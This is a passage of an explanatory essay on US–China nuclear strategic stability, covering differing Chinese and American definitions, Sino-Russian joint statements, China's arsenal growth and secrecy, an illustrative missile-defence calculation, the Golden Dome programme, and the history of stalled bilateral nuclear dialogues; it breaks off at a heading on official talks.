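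Readers in Washington would worry about some of the proposed remedies. Some authors said or implied that China might need more warheads, its own missile defences, or space and cyber weapons able to undermine the American nuclear deterrent. A few wanted to reconsider China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first, known as no first use, although Chinese experts say the vast majority of scholars and policymakers remain committed to it.

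These writers extend strategic stability to more kinds of weapon, which is different from extending it to the whole political relationship. Someone who counts cyberattacks and precision missiles because they might destroy China's nuclear forces is still asking who would gain by striking first. Linton Brooks widened the concept in much the same way when he included conventional war. A holist who counts trade sanctions, or American contacts with Taiwan, is asking about the political relationship as a whole.

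Accepting the narrow view doesn't commit an author to preserving the status quo, either. Yang Yuan, another scholar in the sample, argued in 2021 that when both sides would suffer unbearable losses if a conflict got out of control, the side willing to run the greater risk can force the other to concede. In regional disputes, he wrote, American interests are often "not really critical," so nuclear-armed states in the region often have the stronger resolve. Matthew Costlow feared that Beijing would draw this conclusion if the United States acknowledged mutual vulnerability, but Yang drew it without such an acknowledgement.

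Many of the authors also distinguish pure deterrence from warfighting deterrence. Under pure deterrence, a country has nuclear weapons only to threaten retaliation, which fits a policy of no first use. Warfighting deterrence includes plans for limited nuclear use against military targets. Nearly all who applied this distinction to the United States thought it favoured warfighting deterrence. They will probably see Elbridge Colby's remarks in August 2026 about limited nuclear options as confirmation, even if he was also giving up on disarming China.

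The CNA finding conflicts with a familiar American generalisation. A contributor to a 2022 volume from the Pacific Forum, an American institute, wrote that Chinese strategists define stability to include "almost all national security and foreign policy." Kaufman and Waidelich cite the remark and report that most of their sources did not define it so broadly. Both observations could be correct. The CNA study dealt with the military side of strategic stability and drew on texts about deterrence, so it was likely to find many of Li's reductionists. It is good evidence of what Chinese specialists think, but weaker evidence of what the diplomats and political leaders they advise think.

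### What Beijing calls destabilizing

For the government's own position, the joint statements that China has issued with Russia are more informative. The two countries published statements on global strategic stability in 2016 and 2019, and another in Moscow on 8 May 2025. In the text released as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), the two governments objected to:

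- military alliances that expand close to the borders of another nuclear power;
- bases and weapons near those borders that could help to destroy its leadership or nuclear forces, including ground-launched missiles with short flight times;
- Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield, and its interceptors in orbit;
- attack plans that combine precision strikes with missile defence, so that a country could strike first and intercept whatever retaliation remained;
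- "nuclear sharing" and "extended nuclear deterrence," in which allies without nuclear weapons help prepare for nuclear operations;
- AUKUS, the partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, for building facilities in Australia that would support nuclear forces.

An American theorist of the narrow view would recognise much of this list. The two governments also described the link between offensive and defensive arms as a central principle, much as Washington and Moscow once did. But the list includes no Chinese or Russian programmes, not even China's missile silos, which an American would put near the top.

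The item on extended deterrence is harder to reconcile with American policy. Washington believes its promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons helps prevent war. China and Russia say such arrangements could provoke an arms race and raise tensions. The two sides could agree on the narrow definition and still disagree about extended deterrence, because they have opposite beliefs about its effects.

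Elsewhere in the statement, China and Russia take the broad view explicitly. They argue that efforts to reduce strategic risks can't be "sustainable and truly effective" if some participants encroach on the core interests of others. They put preventing crises ahead of attempts to "manage" confrontation, and treat arms control as only one part of reducing strategic risks. Beijing may therefore see an American proposal for a hotline or a missile-launch notification as an attempt to make confrontation safer without ending it.

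The sides can differ in this way even over language they all accept. In November 2026, Xi, Trump and Putin affirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, a principle the five recognised nuclear powers had endorsed in January 2022. China and Russia had said in the 2025 statement that this principle implied nuclear powers should avoid any military confrontation with each other and settle their differences on the basis of mutual respect, acknowledging each other's security interests. An American official could endorse the same principle and mean only that nobody should start a nuclear war.

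Xi and Putin returned to the subject on 20 May 2026, a week after Xi hosted Trump in Beijing. According to The Star's *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US* (2026), they condemned Golden Dome as a threat to global strategic stability and called Washington's nuclear policy "irresponsible." An unofficial translation of their joint statement appears in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*. In the statement, the two governments reaffirmed their 2025 assessments and regretted that the United States had not kept to the limits of New START, the last US–Russian treaty on strategic arms, after it expired in February. They accused Japan of stockpiling sensitive nuclear material with no credible civilian use, and called for an end to nuclear sharing and extended deterrence as soon as possible. They also opposed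 using AI as a geopolitical tool for maintaining hegemony, but in a passage on technology rather than the one on strategic stability.

These are joint documents, so not every line shows what China would have written alone. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, judged that China publicly endorsed the key elements of Russia's antagonistic policy towards Europe for the first time in the May 2026 statement. If so, Beijing may have accepted some Russian language on Europe in exchange for Russian support elsewhere. The passage about Japan seems more likely to reflect China's own views, since Chinese experts were already raising the issue of Japan's plutonium in Beijing in 2015. The demand that nuclear powers respect each other's core interests closely matches what Chinese officials ask of the United States when they speak only for China.

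### Does politics have to come first?

*Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why the experts and the official texts differ. Zhao writes that many Chinese nuclear experts have largely accepted the Western definition of strategic stability, but that Chinese political leaders never have. The leaders use the phrase to mean the stability of the whole relationship. They want the United States, first of all, to accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist peacefully with China and respect its core interests. The phrase caused so much confusion that Zhao stopped using it, and he writes "nuclear stability" for the narrow view and "political stability" for the broad one.

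Zhao says Chinese officials have made it increasingly clear that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they take up nuclear issues. They prefer that leaders first agree on a framework for the relationship, after which lower officials could settle practical matters such as nuclear weapons. In Zhao's account, Xi sees nuclear stability mainly as a means to political stability. Zhao adds that Xi has concentrated power and relaxed earlier limits on the military's nuclear modernisation, while the traditional nuclear experts have lost influence.

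He draws part of his evidence from the build-up itself. If China were mainly responding to American weapons, he argues, it should have reacted more strongly when Ronald Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983 or when George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. It did not significantly expand its nuclear forces after either event. China could also beat a missile shield more cheaply with more manoeuvrable missiles or better decoys than with hundreds of missiles in silos. Shortly before foreign researchers revealed the silos, senior Chinese experts were still arguing that the country's deterrent was largely credible. After the revelation, state media dismissed the silos as windmills and officials later denied any significant expansion, although a government responding to an American threat would have had every reason to say so.

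This evidence is circumstantial, and some of it has another explanation. Silos do help against a disarming first strike, as Zhao acknowledges, and China has long been secretive about its nuclear policy. But the experts' surprise is hard to explain if the build-up simply followed from the theory in their articles. It suggests that the people who made the decision were thinking about something other than second-strike capability, or at least something in addition to it.

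Zhao thinks they had American attitudes in mind. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without nuclear weapons and satellites China could not have been called a major power with significant influence, and in 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status. The 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* goes further, maintaining that strategic deterrence can, under certain conditions, "directly achieve political goals." This claim is unsurprising if *weishe* includes coercion. A larger arsenal might deter an attack and also persuade Washington to treat China with more respect.

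Zhao found no senior official who had explained how more warheads would relieve economic pressure or criticism of the Communist Party, and American experts are puzzled that anyone expects them to. The Cold War is a discouraging precedent, because nuclear weapons helped prevent a direct war between the superpowers but didn't stop sanctions, proxy wars or the political pressure that contributed to the Soviet collapse. Zhao suggests one possible mechanism, which is that China could raise military tension around Taiwan until Washington, fearing a war, reduced official visits to the island. That might work, but it would increase stability in the broad sense by reducing it in the narrow sense.

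The broad view also gives military planners no obvious point at which to stop building weapons. If a country needs ten surviving missiles to deter an attack, its planners can estimate how many to build, but they can't calculate how many would make a rival accept the country's political system. Zhao similarly says that the vagueness of political stability makes it harder to curb excessive spending on nuclear weapons.

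Americans object that the Chinese approach makes nuclear restraint, which should benefit both countries anyway, conditional on political concessions if Beijing will discuss nuclear risks only after Washington respects its core interests. The concessions aren't fixed, either. Zhao notes that China's list of core interests has grown longer and vaguer, and that China has had very little public discussion of what political stability would require in practice.

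American strategists may also doubt that they could ever satisfy China. As Zhao describes their view, much of China's fear of the United States comes from Chinese domestic politics, including tighter control of information and a habit of blaming foreigners for unrest. They don't regard these fears as legitimate security concerns, and they don't think reassurance from Washington would ease them much.

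The Chinese view is that technical measures fail without political trust. According to Li Bin, Chinese scholars see a contradiction in American behaviour because Washington asks to talk about strategic stability while working on Golden Dome and other ways to limit the damage China could do. One explanation he reports is that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues often favour strategic stability but can't stop their decision-makers from abandoning it. If so, reaching an understanding with those Americans has little value.

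This is a good argument against relying on the experts in either delegation. According to Zhao, many of the Chinese experts in these dialogues were surprised by their own government's build-up and have less influence than they used to. The two groups might agree completely on the narrow definition of stability and still be unable to commit either government to it.

The argument for refusing technical talks until politics improves is weaker. Washington and Moscow signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 while they were still rivals, although the Soviet Union had a much larger force to bargain with than China had in 2024. Zhao, who tries to present the Chinese position fairly, judges that making political issues a precondition has been counterproductive. China's reluctance to discuss nuclear weapons has strengthened American support for military countermeasures and brought Washington no closer to the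 political commitment Beijing wants.

Still, he doesn't think the two governments can set politics aside. He recommends that their leaders discuss principles of behaviour from the top down, as Beijing prefers, and that China offer its neighbours assurances against a conventional attack. He also suggests that Beijing work out internally how it would like to be reassured.

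## Why do unequal arsenals and missile defence divide the two sides?

Even if Beijing and Washington both adopted the narrow view, they would still disagree about which weapons are destabilizing, because the United States has about six times as many nuclear warheads as China. Losing ten hidden missiles, or facing a few dozen new interceptors, matters a great deal to a country with a few hundred warheads but little to one with thousands.

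### Counting the warheads

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same figure, and the Pentagon's count is in the low 600s. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700. In December 2025 the Pentagon judged that Chinese production had slowed, but it kept its forecast of 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Since 2023 it has not repeated an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035.

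The three matching figures for China are weaker evidence than three independent counts would be. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda worked on both unofficial estimates. They can reproduce the Pentagon's total from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new silos, so their own figure of 620 includes many warheads for missiles that China is still fielding. They also warn that governments and researchers tend to build on one another's estimates, sometimes without the reader knowing.

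American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon counted a little over 200. Lately the arsenal has grown faster than expected. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, as saying that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made." His remark is understandable given recent growth, but the 1984 and 1999 projections were too high.

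The comparison also depends on whether one counts deployed warheads or launchers. China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda think it may have deployed up to 34 of them, out of roughly 4,000 deployed worldwide. But they also estimate that China, which has been building about 350 new missile silos, already has more launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than either the United States or Russia. An American who counts launchers may conclude that China has caught up, while a Chinese officer who counts deployed warheads can reasonably feel that it is far behind.

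### Hiding as protection

China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s but kept very few of them for a long time. Li Bin explains in his Brookings essay that so small an arsenal could hardly have survived a nuclear attack, so China relied on "quantitative ambiguity." It didn't say how many weapons it had, which made an attacker less confident of destroying them all. Li cites Wu Riqiang's 2013 paper on Chinese nuclear strategy, *Certainty of Uncertainty*.

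An example with invented numbers shows why this helped. Suppose the United States knows about 20 Chinese missiles, and an attack would destroy 90 percent of the missiles it targets. On average, two would survive. If China has five more missiles that the United States doesn't know about, seven would survive. China would have to build another 50 missiles that the United States could see and target to get the same five extra survivors. China doesn't even need to have the five hidden missiles, as long as no American president can be confident that they don't exist.

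Hiding the number of missiles costs almost nothing, but it works only as long as the attacker doesn't know the number. Li writes that as American detection improved, this was no longer enough, and China put missiles on submarines and land vehicles. It then had to conceal where its missiles were as well as how many it had. The United States has since improved its tracking of Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and it is trying to monitor mobile missiles from space. AI may make that search easier.

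The United States and China disagree about transparency because their arsenals are unequal. In 1990 Washington and Moscow could promise to exchange force plans every year because each had thousands of warheads and lost little by letting the other count them. If China had announced that it owned 20 missiles, it would have told an attacker how many to destroy.

China's secrecy itself alarms American officials. Chinese officials say they keep their arsenal at the "minimum level required for national security" but, as Kristensen and colleagues point out, have never defined how large that is. China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. American officials planning forces for the 2030s without such figures will probably assume the worst and buy weapons accordingly, which gives China another reason to conceal and expand its arsenal.

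The Chinese case for secrecy was stronger when the arsenal was tiny. Now that China has 620 warheads, announcing the total would help an attacker much less, and commercial satellites have already photographed the silos. But outsiders can't easily see which silos contain missiles. The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in its three new fields, but Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. This may be quantitative ambiguity on a larger scale, since an attacker who can't distinguish full silos from empty ones has to aim at all 320.

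China is not unusual in withholding the size of its arsenal. Most nuclear-armed states have never disclosed theirs, and Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing its figures. The declarations that Washington and Moscow exchanged under New START ended with the treaty. Beijing can fairly ask why it should start publishing numbers when other states are disclosing less.

However, China could be more open in some ways with very little risk to its missiles. In September 2024 it notified the United States, France and other countries before it test-launched an ICBM, but not Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer to China. A notice like that can prevent a false alarm without revealing where China's other missiles are.

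### A promise to go second

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated in late 2025 that this applies "at any time and under any circumstances." The promise makes it more important for Chinese missiles to survive an attack, because keeping it rules out firing vulnerable missiles first to avoid losing them.

Many Americans don't fully believe China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so a larger Chinese arsenal worries them more. The Federation of American Scientists account of the 2015 meeting in Beijing traces their doubts to the Soviet Union, which made the same promise. After the Cold War, Americans saw Soviet plans and learned that Moscow had been prepared to fire first in some circumstances. The visitor who wrote the account nevertheless came to think that the Chinese experts were sincere. One expert in Shanghai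 said that China, if attacked, could wait hours or even days before retaliating and offer a peace deal in the meantime.

Storing warheads apart from missiles is probably the best physical evidence for the promise, because a country preparing a surprise attack would be unlikely to keep most of its warheads in storage. But China could change this arrangement quickly. It has also moved from liquid-fuel rockets that take time to prepare towards solid-fuel missiles that it can fire at short notice.

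The Pentagon thinks China intends to adopt launch on warning, which the Chinese military calls an "early warning counterstrike." In a November 2021 exercise, instructors told a Chinese missile battalion that an enemy strike would kill it in five minutes. The usual procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. (Chinese accounts didn't specify whether the unit was nuclear or conventional.)

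A Chinese general could regard a launch on warning of an attack as retaliation, and so as consistent with China's no-first-use policy. But if the warning was false, China would have started a nuclear war. The United States is in a weak position to object, because it and Russia both have silos and early-warning systems that allow them to do the same, and both insist that this is stabilizing.

China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first may have exceptions. Chinese officials have privately said in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if someone attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon believes Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in a war over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Kristensen and colleagues found little evidence that the government has abandoned its no-first-use policy.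 They think the United States and China both appear to keep the option of first use in a high-stakes clash over Taiwan.

### Is China restoring the balance or upsetting it?

The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China described the American homeland as "increasingly vulnerable" to nuclear, cyber and space threats, according to Breaking Defense (2025). But in the theory that Schelling and his colleagues developed, nuclear stability depends on both the United States and China being vulnerable to retaliation.

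American officials worry about what a more secure China would do. The Biden administration wrote in its 2022 nuclear review, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, that a larger arsenal could give China "new options" to coerce others, including through military provocations against American allies. This worry is another instance of the stability–instability paradox. The Pentagon also thinks China is probably pursuing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, which would suit its accurate regional missiles. China doesn't need such weapons to threaten American cities. They would be more useful in a limited nuclear war in Asia, though perhaps only for answering a limited American attack in kind. Elbridge Colby appears to want more American weapons of this sort.

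Li Bin thinks the growth of China's arsenal generally helps maintain stability, because it helps ensure that both countries can retaliate. In his view, some Americans object because they are used to nuclear superiority over China and don't think about its arsenal in terms of strategic stability.

The two readings differ this much even though few independent experts expect China to match the American arsenal soon. Even 1,500 warheads, the highest of the Pentagon's recent projections, would be less than half the American stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues also suggest that a larger force could make Chinese leaders less afraid of losing it, and so less likely to overreact in a crisis.

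Zhao doubts that American weapons explain China's build-up. He notes that Russian planners were also seriously worried about American missile defence, but mostly responded by designing new kinds of delivery system rather than building hundreds of silos. He grants that New START limited Russia and that Russia already had a large arsenal. More recently, Semafor reported that he thinks the build-up came largely from a belief that China's perceived weakness was inviting American assertiveness.

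### How a small shield threatens a small force

How many warheads China needs for retaliation depends partly on American missile defences. The following figures are purely illustrative. Assume that:

- an American first strike destroys 90 percent of China's missiles, each of which carries one warhead;
- each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting its target, independently of the others;
- the United States has 44 interceptors and fires at most four at any one warhead.

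If China starts with 20 missiles, two survive. The United States fires four interceptors at each, and a warhead gets through only if all four miss, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The chance that at least one of the two gets through is 1 − (15/16)², or about 12 percent.

If China starts with 200 missiles and 20 survive, there are only enough interceptors to fire two at each warhead. Ignoring the four left over, each warhead then has a 25 percent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or about 99.7 percent, and on average five do.

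If the United States responds by increasing its interceptors to 80, it can again fire four at each warhead, and the chance that at least one warhead gets through falls to about 72 percent. The table shows two more cases.

| Chinese missiles | Warheads launched | Interceptors | Chance at least one arrives | Average number arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, after a first strike | 2 | 44 | 12% | 0.125 |
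| 200, after a first strike | 20 | 44 | 99.7% | 5 |
| 200, after a first strike | 20 | 80 | 72% | 1.25 |
| 400, after a first strike | 40 | 80 | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 20, with no first strike | 20 | 44 | 99.7% | 5 |

If China launched its 20 missiles before any American attack, an average of five would get through American missile defences. Those defences would probably stop every missile that survived an American first strike. This is why Chinese experts are not reassured when Americans call missile defence purely defensive.

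The example also fits both readings of the Chinese build-up. Going from 20 missiles to 200 is a tenfold expansion that any American planner would notice. With 20 missiles China would probably fail to retaliate, and with 200 it would almost certainly succeed, but it still wouldn't have enough to disarm the United States. When the United States adds interceptors and China goes to 400 missiles, more warheads get through than before the interceptors were added.

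China may not need 99.7 percent, since even a 12 percent chance of losing an American city might deter nearly any president. Li says only Washington can say whether a limited ability to retaliate deters it, and Chinese planners would understandably rather not depend on the answer.

Decoys are the most important thing the example leaves out. If each surviving missile also releases nine objects that the defence can't distinguish from its warhead, two survivors look like 20 targets. The United States can then fire only two interceptors at each target, and the chance that at least one warhead arrives rises from 12 to 44 percent. The interceptors' misses probably wouldn't be independent either, because a decoy or software fault that makes one miss may well make all four miss.

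Other omitted factors also help China, such as missiles with several warheads or a launch on warning before the strike lands. But some help the United States. An attack on Chinese communications might prevent the surviving crews from receiving an order to fire, and better tracking might allow the United States to destroy more than 90 percent of the missiles on the ground.

### From Star Wars to Golden Dome

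Chinese experts have made some version of this argument since the 1980s. When Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, known as "Star Wars," in 1983, they were particularly concerned about weapons in space. Li says this concern led to China's long diplomatic effort to keep such weapons out of space. The United States never built Reagan's shield because it proved too expensive and too difficult.

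In the late 1990s the United States turned to a smaller national system, with interceptors on land and at sea that destroy a warhead by colliding with it. American officials said this was for "rogue states" such as North Korea. Zhang (2025) recalls in *America's 'Golden Dome'*, a China Daily commentary, that US missile defence reviews consistently stated that China and Russia were not the focus, even after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. According to Li, China never got any explanation beyond this and a statement that the system was defensive.

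The American assurance may well have been sincere. But interceptors designed to stop a handful of North Korean missiles might also work against the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. The United States has since tested another interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, against a target resembling an ICBM.

In July 2016 the United States announced that it would deploy a Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) battery in South Korea. THAAD interceptors hit missiles near the end of their flight, so they could not have stopped a Chinese missile on its way to California. Chinese experts were more worried about the battery's radar, which might be able to see into China and help other American defences tell warheads from decoys. Because decoys matter so much in the example, a radar that helped identify them could weaken China's ability to retaliate without destroying anything.

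Washington insisted that the battery was there solely because of North Korea. China retaliated with an extended campaign of economic coercion against South Korea, according to *China’s Responses to the U.S. “Golden Dome” Missile Defense Initiative* (Van Oudenaren, 2025). Seoul faced a real threat, and neither it nor Washington could prove how the United States would use the radar's data in a war with China.

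Zhao (2020), in *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense*, hoped that dispelling some misperceptions about missile defence could help forestall an arms race. That became harder in January 2025, when Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack, including those by major powers such as China and Russia. The system, now called Golden Dome, would combine existing defences with new sensors and with interceptors in orbit. The orbital interceptors would hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when their engines are still burning.

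In May 2025 Trump put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion and promised to finish it in about three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now estimates $185 billion through 2035 and has divided the work into two stages. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that the first stage is meant to deter an attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on a country's leaders. The second, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system that fully meets Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's figure is lower partly because it covers a shorter period and perhaps a less ambitious shield.

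Congress has provided nearly $25 billion for Golden Dome so far. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the programme has committed all of it to contracts and other obligations and still aims for a first operational capability by the summer of 2028. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion in one-time money and only $398 million through the regular defence budget. Senate appropriators objected in November 2026 and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead. Guetlein had warned in August that the programme was at risk unless Congress agreed on how to fund it.

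The interceptors in orbit are the least certain part. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so the United States would need a great many to keep a few within range of China's launch sites at any moment. Van Oudenaren found Chinese state media citing an American Physical Society estimate that stopping ten solid-fuel ICBMs would take about 16,000 interceptors. They also cited a former Pentagon space official who thought the United States could assemble 273 within months and intercept 96 percent of its targets. Such different figures presumably rest on very different assumptions about the attack.

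In April 2026 the US Space Force said it had awarded contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies to develop these weapons. Bloomberg News reported that by the end of November the Pentagon had cut five of them from parts of the competition because they had performed poorly at the first milestone, according to a Reuters story carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (*SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but is still competing to build hardware.

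The Congressional Budget Office thinks Golden Dome's orbital interceptors alone could cost more than $700 billion, according to *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws partly on Bloomberg. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with the interceptors unless the cost is acceptable. The Democrats, who will take control of Congress in January, already doubt that the United States needs Golden Dome.

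### Has Washington abandoned stability?

Guo Xiaobing, who directs arms control research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, argues that Golden Dome is the first US strategic missile defence openly aimed at peer or near-peer competitors. Li Bin goes further, saying that from a Chinese perspective this amounts to the "public abandonment of strategic stability."

The word "first" is a little too strong, since Reagan spoke publicly of intercepting Soviet missiles. But the policy is a clear break with the assurances Washington gave after 2002. Guo objects especially to "left-of-launch" defence, stopping missiles before they leave the ground. If China thought the United States might do this at the start of a crisis, it would have a reason to fire early. A reductionist should find left-of-launch defence more worrying than the interceptors. An unsigned article in China-US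 Focus, which also published Guo's commentary, adds that boost-phase interceptions would typically happen over the other country's territory and carry a high risk of escalation.

Many Chinese analysts also doubt that Golden Dome will work, but the writer in China-US Focus argues that even a flawed shield could make Americans overconfident and more willing to threaten nuclear war. This is possible, though a president would have to ignore a lot of advice. The writer's argument also implies that Beijing would object to any American shield, either because it weakened China's ability to retaliate or because it made Washington more reckless.

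Some American supporters of the project don't claim that it preserves mutual vulnerability. *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that the United States should rest its security on superiority rather than "hope" that China and Russia will suddenly stop expanding their forces. This is an argument for damage limitation, and it more or less concedes Guo's point. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* calls the system expensive, ineffective and destabilizing, and suggests that giving it up could be a symbolic step towards compromise with Xi and Putin.

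The case for the first stage alone is stronger. A decapitation strike is meant to prevent retaliation by killing the people who would order it. Protecting those people therefore helps secure American second-strike capability, much as putting missiles on submarines does, so a strict believer in the narrow view should approve. But interceptors able to stop a small surprise attack on Washington could also stop a small Chinese retaliation. The charge of abandonment fits Trump's order better than it fits the system Guetlein plans to have ready by 2028, but Chinese planners have to prepare for both.

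Americans also point to what China is building. *Golden Dome*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Allen Zhang, 2025), presents the shield as an answer to China's interest in a fractional orbital bombardment system. China has tested such a weapon, which travels part of the way around the Earth in orbit and so can approach from directions that American radars don't cover well. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*, a survey of Chinese and Russian reactions, predicts that China will invest further in this system and in hypersonic missiles because they help it get past American defences. Each country can therefore cite the other's programme as the reason for its own, which is how arms-race stability breaks down.

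China has missile defence ambitions too. Asia Times, drawing on a Chinese academic paper about combining early-warning data from many sensors, reports plans for a nationwide network. A paper is far from a working shield, but it weakens the argument that strategic defences are destabilizing in principle. Chinese experts could fairly answer, for now, that a Chinese shield would face an American arsenal of 3,700 warheads and could hardly threaten the United States' ability to retaliate. Zhao suggests in *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability* that China's programme could help, because the two governments might find it easier to talk about missile defence if both were working on it.

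The silos that China began building in 2020 can't be a response to Golden Dome, which Trump ordered five years later. CSIS's survey of reactions to the shield suggests that China will probably see it as proof that it was right to build up. The survey also warns that Golden Dome could influence China's forces before the design is settled, and even if the United States drops the project after Trump leaves office.

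## Why do nuclear talks between the two countries keep stalling?

American and Chinese officials last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to hold another round. In the decades before that, scientists, academics and retired officers held most of the talks, and politics often interrupted those too.

The Chinese scholar Zhu Junwei puts the lack of a shared definition of strategic stability first among Beijing's reasons for avoiding an official dialogue on it. Beijing has blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, and Li Bin adds American sanctions. Another explanation is that China would rather wait until its forces have grown.

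Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If definitions were the obstacle, talks should break down over what to discuss, and go better among people who share a definition or don't need one. If Taiwan and sanctions were the obstacle, talks should break down after political quarrels. If China were waiting, it should refuse talks that might limit its arsenal even when relations are good, but have little reason to refuse others.

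### The laboratories

Li's Brookings essay recounts the exchanges from the Chinese side. In the 1980s, nuclear scientists from the two countries discussed a test ban, Ronald Reagan's missile shield and nuclear winter. In the early 1990s, China showed American scientists around its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site. The American government had indicated it would receive Chinese scientists at the Nevada Test Site in return, but it later refused. Li says Chinese organisers have worried ever since that the American government would obstruct the next exchange too.

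In the mid-1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories nevertheless began an official programme of technical exchanges. It ended after the Cox Report of May 1999, in which a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon designs. Chinese nuclear scientists also found it harder to get American visas. Scientists on both sides tried to restart the programme under George W. Bush and again under Barack Obama. According to Li, both attempts failed because the American side would not acknowledge that the earlier exchanges had been "mutually beneficial." Endorsing that phrase would have been politically risky for an American official after the Cox Report.

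Li is defending China's record, and an American history would cover espionage in more detail. But neither account has much to do with the meaning of strategic stability. The laboratories often discussed other matters, such as how to protect nuclear materials, and a scandal ended their programme.

A series of arms control conferences in Monterey, California, ran from 1998 to 2016. Li writes that after Bush took office in 2001, his administration asked the organisers to remove strategic stability from the agenda, which left topics such as non-proliferation. He sees this as evidence of American ambivalence, and it at least suggests that Washington, like Beijing, has avoided the subject. The administration was about to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and a session on strategic stability would have given Chinese experts an obvious place to complain about the withdrawal.

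### Fifteen years of unofficial talks

The most sustained attempt at nuclear talks was a Track 1.5 dialogue, an unofficial one that some officials attend in a private capacity. The Cipher Brief's *What the Chinese Think They Know About US Nuclear Strategy* dates the series from 2004 to 2019. The meetings alternated between Beijing and Hawaii. According to a Pacific Forum review, the Americans wanted to learn China's priorities, including what its officials did not want to discuss, and to lay a foundation for official talks.

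Differing definitions of strategic stability caused trouble in the unofficial dialogues. Santoro (2022), in *二轨和1.5轨中美战略核对话*, recalls that the American experts tended to define the term narrowly, while their Chinese counterparts included all of foreign policy. The two sides needed several years to build enough trust, or at least enough agreement on how to talk to each other, for a substantive discussion.

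More senior people began to attend the talks, including Chinese military officers who worked on nuclear weapons. In a parallel effort, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and its Chinese counterparts published a bilingual glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008. This is fairly good evidence that people can work around different definitions if they keep meeting. But Santoro says that for a long time the participants mostly explained their positions and rarely discussed what to do about their differences.

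By February 2015 the Americans thought the unofficial talks had served their purpose. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro 2015), a report on the ninth round, was subtitled "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue," meaning official talks between the governments. The Chinese government did not move to official talks, and four years later the American side suspended the unofficial ones.

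One Chinese explanation for this reluctance was inexperience. At an event summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Making U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Dialogue Effective* (2011), Li Bin said that China's missile force avoided talks with the Pentagon because it lacked confidence. Its officers had military rather than scientific training, and the force had little experience of nuclear diplomacy. Zhu gave a similar explanation in 2024, adding that military reforms had brought in new officials who did not know the traditional concepts well. This is plausible, since American negotiators have over 60 years of practice with Moscow. But inexperience is a poor reason to keep avoiding talks, because officials learn to negotiate mostly by taking part in them.

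American sanctions made the unofficial dialogues harder to staff. In September 2018 Washington sanctioned the Chinese military's Equipment Development Department and its leaders for buying Russian weapons, and barred the leaders from getting visas. Li says the department and its subordinate units were an important source of expertise for the dialogues.

Some meetings continued. In December 2019, five Americans and 20 Chinese scholars and former officials met in Shanghai for two days, according to Pugwash's *The Sino-US Nuclear Strategic Relationship and International Security* (2019). The pandemic then stopped in-person sessions.

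### The official attempts

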